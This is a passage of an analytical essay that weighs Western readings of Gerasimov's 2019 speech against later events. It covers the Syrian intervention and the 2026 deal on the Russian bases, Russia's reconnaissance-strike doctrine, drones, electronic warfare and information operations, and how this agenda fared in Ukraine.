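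Fridman thought this too dismissive. He read the passages on limited actions, new weapons, professional soldiers and stockpiles as a single argument that Russia needed a highly professional intervention force, able to act anywhere in the world under the protection of modern nuclear weapons. He argued that the West habitually dismissed Moscow's announcements and would be "surprised" again in a few years when Russia sent such a force abroad.

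He named Felgenhauer as another analyst who had brushed the message aside. The description fits poorly, because Felgenhauer never mentions limited actions in his Eurasia Daily Monitor article. He compares Gerasimov's call to fill the arsenals in peacetime with the Soviet build-up, which he thinks helped to ruin the Soviet Union, and warns that the result could be as devastating as in 1991. His warning is about the cost of preparing for a big war, and a strategy of sending 50 aircraft and relying on someone else's army is closer to a way of avoiding that cost.

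Johnson and Stefanovich disagreed about how new the idea was. Johnson called it a new label for an old policy. Russia's military doctrines of 2000, 2010 and 2014 all allow the use of troops abroad, and the 1993 doctrine uses the Soviet phrase "military assistance to other states". Moscow had also sent forces to Angola, Afghanistan, Georgia and Ukraine. Stefanovich wrote in The Moscow Times that the strategy was somewhat new, and perhaps the first theoretical justification for operations in remote theaters such as Syria.

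Both can be right, because a doctrine that permits operations abroad doesn't explain how to carry one out, and Gerasimov at least began to explain it. Johnson himself noticed that the speech separated distant operations from those in neighboring countries. He gave a political reason, that Moscow disputes its neighbors' sovereignty, and a practical one, that supplying a force in Syria is much harder than crossing into Crimea. He also expected that success in Syria would lead Russia to prepare for more expeditions.

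For a while, Russia did treat the Syrian campaign as a model. Clark found that Russian exercises increasingly involved foreign partners, and that the Kavkaz-2020 maneuvers simulated a conflict like the Syrian one. He judged that Russia was "likely applying this model" in Libya, which is the clearest case of an analyst tying a later operation to Gerasimov's concept. He also saw the Kremlin using lessons from Syria in Nagorno-Karabakh, the region over which Armenia and Azerbaijan fought in 2020, but this claim is vaguer and could mean almost anything from better staff work to a full copy of the strategy.

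### After Assad

When Putin reduced the force in Syria in 2017, Gerasimov said in an interview that TASS reported that Syrian officers had learned to fight and could defend their own territory. He said the Russians left at the two bases would be "sufficient to maintain stability and territorial integrity of Syria", and that the bases were there to prevent a return to the situation before September 2015.

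Russian forces in Syria did not prevent rebels from overthrowing Assad in December 2024. Within days Russia was visibly preparing to withdraw troops and equipment from Hmeimim and its naval base at Tartus, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 17, 2024*, although neither Moscow nor the new authorities seemed sure what would happen to the bases.

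The collapse came partly because Russia was in the third year of its full-scale war in Ukraine and had little to spare. But it also exposed a weakness in the strategy. Russia could keep its own force small only as long as a local army did the fighting, and when that army gave way, 50 aircraft or even 100 couldn't hold the country. Gerasimov had said much less about how to leave behind a government that could survive than about how to enter a war and win battles. Clark had noted in 2021 that the Russian military had once again failed to develop a theory of counterinsurgency.

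Even so, the intervention kept Assad in power for nine more years, and Russia has not lost everything it gained. Putin courted the new Islamist government, and on 9 August 2026, after 18 months of negotiations, Syria announced a memorandum of understanding on the bases. Al-Monitor's *Syria and Russia reach deal on future of Tartous and Hmeimim bases* (2026) reports that under the memorandum the Syrian state takes over the civilian facilities, including Hmeimim airport and the commercial berth at Tartus. The two countries were to turn the military sites into joint training centers within three months. A Syrian source quoted in Ynetnews' *Russia to retain forces in Syria* (2026) said that Russian troops would stay.

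By late September, the reported progress was on the civilian side. *Syria begins rehabilitation of Latakia airport as part of aviation recovery plan* (Jeles, 2026) describes the start of work to restore passenger flights. *Syria and Russia save face with deal on military bases* (Oweis, 2026) presents the deal as a bargain in which Moscow keeps its access and Damascus regains authority over stretches of coast that had been closed to it. Russia therefore stays as a guest of the people it once bombed, with much less freedom in how it uses the bases.

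These events favor McDermott over Fridman. According to Naharnet's *Syria says reached deal with Moscow on fate of Russian bases* (2026), Hmeimim and Tartus were Russia's only two official military bases outside the former Soviet Union. A force meant to act worldwide would need more than two such bases, and Russia's hold on these is now less secure. Libya suggests that the model could be used elsewhere, as Stefanovich thought possible, but one likely case falls far short of a global capability. Felgenhauer's fear of overreach is more plausible after 2022, though the strain has come from a huge war in Ukraine rather than from overfilled arsenals.

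Fridman's forecast partly came true. Within three years, Russia sent an army abroad in the name of protecting its interests, and many in the West were surprised. But Russia used a different kind of force from the one he had described. It invaded a neighbor with its own ground troops and no large local army fighting alongside them, giving up the features that had kept the Syrian campaign small.

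## Drones, robots, electronic warfare and the information sphere

Gerasimov set out most of his technical agenda while discussing limited actions. He wanted a single system for finding targets, commanding troops and striking, and much wider use of military robots, above all drones. He also wanted to build a defense against enemy drones and precision weapons around electronic warfare, which means jamming, deceiving or disabling an enemy's radio, radar and navigation signals.

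Johnson treated robots, drones and electronic warfare as requirements for operations beyond Russian territory. Thomas listed them as directions for strategy in general, which seems the better reading. Gerasimov had presented nearly the same list in March 2018, and Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Gerasimov Outlines Russian General Staff’s Perspectives on Future Warfare* described it at the time as preparation for a high-technology opponent, most likely the United States.

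### From sensor to weapon

*The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans 2026), a study for the Royal United Services Institute in London, traces the idea of a unified strike system to the 1980s, when Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov and other Soviet thinkers worried about American plans for guided weapons. They expected that armies under constant observation would have to scatter into small units, with gaps between them and no safe areas behind them.

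The Soviet answer was the reconnaissance-strike complex. Grau and Bartles (2018), in *The Russian Reconnaissance Fire Complex Comes of Age*, describe it as long-range precision weapons linked to real-time intelligence. In outline, it works like this:

1. A drone, another sensor or a soldier finds a target and records its coordinates.
2. A data link carries the coordinates to a command post, where officers use an automated system to assign the target to a weapon within range.
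3. The missile battery, aircraft or ship receives the coordinates and fires.

Speed matters because many of the best targets move, and even an accurate weapon will miss a missile launcher that has driven away by the time the order arrives. In the 2018 speech, as SpaceWatch.Global quotes it, Gerasimov said that Russia was developing an automated system shared by all the services. It should make the cycle from reconnaissance to destruction 2 to 2.5 times shorter and targeting 1.5 to 2 times more accurate. Thomas gives only the higher figure for speed. Gerasimov didn't say how long the cycle took at the time. The improvements were a goal, and a year later he was asking researchers to help create such a system.

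Russian theorists distinguish between reconnaissance-*fire*, in which battalions and brigades direct artillery, and reconnaissance-*strike*, in which armies use scarcer weapons at longer range. Kofman and colleagues reproduce a Russian scheme from 2012 that divides the battlefield by distance, and Kaushal and Cranny-Evans add typical weapons:

| Distance behind the enemy's front line | Russian concept | Typical weapons |
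|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 km | Direct contact | Small arms, artillery |
| Up to about 40 km | Reconnaissance-fire complex | Artillery, rockets, drones that dive onto a target |
| Up to 200 km | Reconnaissance-strike complex | Multiple rocket launchers, aircraft |
| Up to 500 km or more | Reconnaissance-strike system | Iskander and similar missiles |
| Beyond 500 km | Information-strike system | Long-range cruise and ballistic missiles |

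In 2021 Kofman and colleagues thought the two complexes would probably merge as artillery gained range and precision. Gerasimov wanted a unified system that went further, directing both battlefield and strategic non-nuclear weapons.

### What "robotization" covers

In MEMRI's translation, Gerasimov calls for "wide-scale use of military robotic complexes, primarily UAVs" (unmanned aerial vehicles, or drones). "Robotization" in this sense includes drones that a soldier steers throughout. Gerasimov does not mention artificial intelligence or weapons that choose their own targets in any of the English translations of the speech.

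Journalists had credited Gerasimov with an interest in AI in 2018. Defense One's *Russian Military Chief Lays Out the Kremlin’s High-Tech War Plans* (2018) lists AI among the features of Russia's future strategies, and SpaceWatch.Global reports that he expected it to control automated weapons. But in the sentence that SpaceWatch.Global then quotes, Gerasimov mentions only precision and other new weapons, "including robotic ones". He may have said more than the news agencies quoted. The Russian military was certainly interested in AI, because Kofman and colleagues include AI-assisted links between sensors and command systems among the trends shaping it in 2021, but the 2019 speech isn't good evidence of that interest.

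Gerasimov's speech contains little about what kinds of drones Russia needed or how many. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater craft, was the only drone among the new weapons he praised by name.

Some of Gerasimov's audience doubted that drones would change much. In February 2020 Sergei Chvarkov, a professor at the Academy of Military Sciences, argued that robots and massed drones might work well together without essentially changing the character of war. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russian Military Science Promotes Innovation in Future Warfare* pairs his argument with a Russian newspaper's report that the state planned to buy 900 tanks by 2027, including 500 of the new T-14 Armata. The plan shows that Russia still expected a lot from heavy armor, though it doesn't rule out buying drones as well.

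### Jamming as defense and attack

A jammer can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator, or drown out the satellite signal that guides a bomb. In MEMRI's version of the speech, Gerasimov says electronic warfare has already "played" the decisive role against such weapons, while in Thomas's version he predicts that it will. The past tense is plausible because the statement comes straight after a passage on Syria, but the militants there were a much easier test than a NATO air force would be.

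Gerasimov valued electronic warfare because it could act selectively, depending on the target's type and structure and on timing. Selectivity matters to an army that wants more drones, because indiscriminate jamming would also disrupt its own. He asked researchers to design a counter-drone system for all the armed forces and to combine Russia's main electronic warfare systems into one.

Russian theorists were at least as interested in attack. Kofman and colleagues describe a school of thought about "disorganization", which means interrupting the flow of information through an enemy's command system and isolating its parts from each other. Jamming would create confusion, and missiles would make it worse by hitting what still worked. A 2011 article in a Russian military journal described a hypothetical "information-strike operation" along 300 to 400 kilometers of front and up to 500 kilometers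 deep.

This approach is attractive to anyone facing a reconnaissance-strike system, because cutting the link between the sensor and the gun can be as useful as destroying the gun. Russian writers recognized that this is difficult against a well-equipped army, which sends the same information by several routes.

### The appeal to the scientists

Gerasimov wanted the General Staff's academy and the Academy of Military Sciences to lead this research. According to Eurasia Daily Monitor, the Academy of Military Sciences had about 2,000 members in 2018, 72 percent of whom were retired officers or reservists. They had a lot of experience, but the academy was a less obvious place to find robotics specialists.

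In a second article on the speech, McDermott concentrates on this appeal. He recalls that Gerasimov complained in 2013 that Russian military science was much weaker than it had been before the Second World War. Gerasimov's models were Svechin and other Soviet theorists such as Georgy Isserson, who wrote in 1940 that future wars would begin with forces already in place. The theorists Gerasimov cited are awkward examples for a general asking his own scholars to be bold because, as McDermott notes, the Soviet regime punished them all, executing some and exiling others within the country.

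McDermott concludes that the General Staff's confidence will probably center on preemption. He bases this partly on Gerasimov's demand for "preemptive" research, but there the word only means that theory should stay ahead of practice. McDermott also quotes Gerasimov's call to act quickly and preempt the enemy, which is much stronger evidence.

Some evidence counts against Thomas's guess that Gerasimov returned to old themes because researchers hadn't been heeding him. MITRE's *Russian Military Art and Advanced Weaponry* (2021) collects work by Russian analysts who did take up his request, on subjects including long-range strike, space, maneuver and the modeling of war. Much of this work may have come after the speech, but journal articles on disorganization began appearing years before it.

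Slow procurement would explain the repetition at least as well. Thomas himself reports that a Putin decree of May 2012 had already made priorities of drones, "robotized strike systems", electronic warfare, precision weapons and the means of fighting them. All of these were still on the list seven years later. Building a unified strike system requires factories, electronics and trained crews, so it takes longer than writing scholarly articles about one.

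### One short passage on information

The "information sphere" is a Russian term for data networks and public opinion, treated as one area of conflict. Gerasimov said that military science had until recently studied war on land, in the air and at sea, but that future wars would extend into this sphere. He said information technology was becoming one of the most promising types of weapon. Because the sphere has no clear national borders, a state can use it to secretly and remotely affect another country's critical infrastructure and population.

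Kramer's *New York Times* article, *Russian General Pitches 'Information' Operations as a Form of War* (2019), does not quote this passage, despite its headline. It appeared on the day of the speech, before *Krasnaya Zvezda* had printed the text, and is mostly about "hybrid war". Its closest reference is a line about Syria, where Russia had combined a small force with "information" operations.

In the corresponding part of the speech, Gerasimov names "information superiority" as a condition for success. Kofman and colleagues use that phrase for one aim of disrupting an enemy's command system, a meaning that has little to do with propaganda. Kramer's headline may therefore result partly from the several meanings of "information".

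The passage is short, as Fridman suggests, at roughly 150 words in MEMRI's translation. He also compares it with American doctrine to show that Gerasimov's view was neither new nor especially Russian, but this argument is weaker. The definition he quotes from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff covers efforts to influence or disrupt an adversary's decisions "during military operations". Gerasimov was talking about whole populations and did not limit his point to military operations.

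Fridman doesn't discuss Gerasimov's statement that work on preparing and conducting information activity was, in Johnson's translation, "the most important task of military science". This would justify Kramer's headline only if taken alone, because Gerasimov described other things in similar terms in the same speech. He called the search for strategies against different enemies a matter of "paramount importance", named the combat power of the armed forces as the priority of military strategy, and said that the "main thing" for military science was continuous research into future conflicts.

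The passage also looks less dramatic beside Gerasimov's earlier remarks. According to Thomas, he said after the Kavkaz-2016 exercise that information warfare was "comparable to effective engagement" and might at some stage even prevail. In 2019 he was more cautious, insisting that the armed forces have the decisive role in war. Chvarkov went much further the following year, writing that cyberweapons could be many times more effective than physical destruction and that the side with information superiority would win.

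Fridman is right that the passage carries little weight in the speech, but that doesn't mean information operations mattered little to Russia. Gerasimov was speaking mainly about preparing for and fighting wars, and states use these methods heavily in peacetime. In the best-known example, which Kramer mentions, Russia's military intelligence agency hacked Democratic Party computers in 2016. The agency is formally subordinate to Gerasimov.

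### The agenda in Ukraine

Russia had some of what Gerasimov asked for well before he gave the speech. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans report that in the fighting at Debaltseve and Donetsk airport in 2014 and 2015, Russian units routinely struck Ukrainian forces within minutes of finding them. CNA (2019) described a nearly finished reorganization of the army in which commanders would use drones and automated command systems to direct artillery and missiles. Kofman and colleagues report that by 2021 brigades and divisions had their own drone companies, though long-range precision weapons remained scarce.

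The system then performed poorly in the full-scale invasion of 2022. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans call Russia's approach theoretically sophisticated but say that Russia had too few munitions and struggled to keep the battlefield under effective observation. Russia had wrongly assumed that frontline troops could quickly turn a sighting into a strike and that salvos of cruise missiles could disorganize Ukraine's rear.

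The Kremlin's description of the invasion as a "special military operation" may have made things worse. In Russian military thought, the scale of a conflict helps determine which weapons planners expect to use, and this label implied limited operations with specific goals and a timetable. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans argue that the label affected the planning for precision weapons at the start.

Since then Russia has moved from relying on massed firepower to "mass precision". From late 2022 it added large numbers of cheap guided weapons to its small stock of sophisticated missiles. The shift includes more accurate artillery and guided weapons that aircraft can launch from a distance, as well as drones. Russia has also trained many reconnaissance soldiers to find small, moving targets. The distinction between reconnaissance-fire and reconnaissance-strike has become less clear, much as Kofman's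 team predicted. Russian forces now routinely use precision weapons to attack Ukrainian guns and wear down troops.

Counter-drone defense has also changed since Gerasimov's speech, which in its English translations relied on electronic warfare to stop drones and didn't mention attacking their operators. Killing a trained operator does more lasting damage than jamming one flight, and the Rubicon Centre, a Russian unit that Kaushal and Cranny-Evans treat as a case study, targets Ukrainian drone operators as well as electronic warfare equipment. It also exploits temporary gaps in air defense.

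The agenda was a fairly good forecast. Gerasimov put drones near the top of his list, while the Russian theorist Vladimir Slipchenko, who had predicted a fragmented battlefield like Ukraine's, expected missiles to create it and didn't foresee the mass use of drones. But Gerasimov seems to have missed how much low cost would matter. The new weapons he boasted about were large and exotic, and Russia ended up needing guided weapons cheap enough to lose every day.

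Opinion in Moscow has changed considerably since Chvarkov's article. In *The Digital War Is the New Reality*, Baluyevsky and Pukhov (2026) write that no expert would deny the "drone revolution" and urge Russia to adapt quickly. Yuri Baluyevsky held Gerasimov's job from 2004 to 2008.

The new weapons have not restored movement to the battlefield. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans find that Russia can increasingly suppress Ukrainian forces without massed artillery, but struggles to turn this into decisive breakthroughs. Russia has also kept its artillery and still concentrates fire where it most wants to advance.
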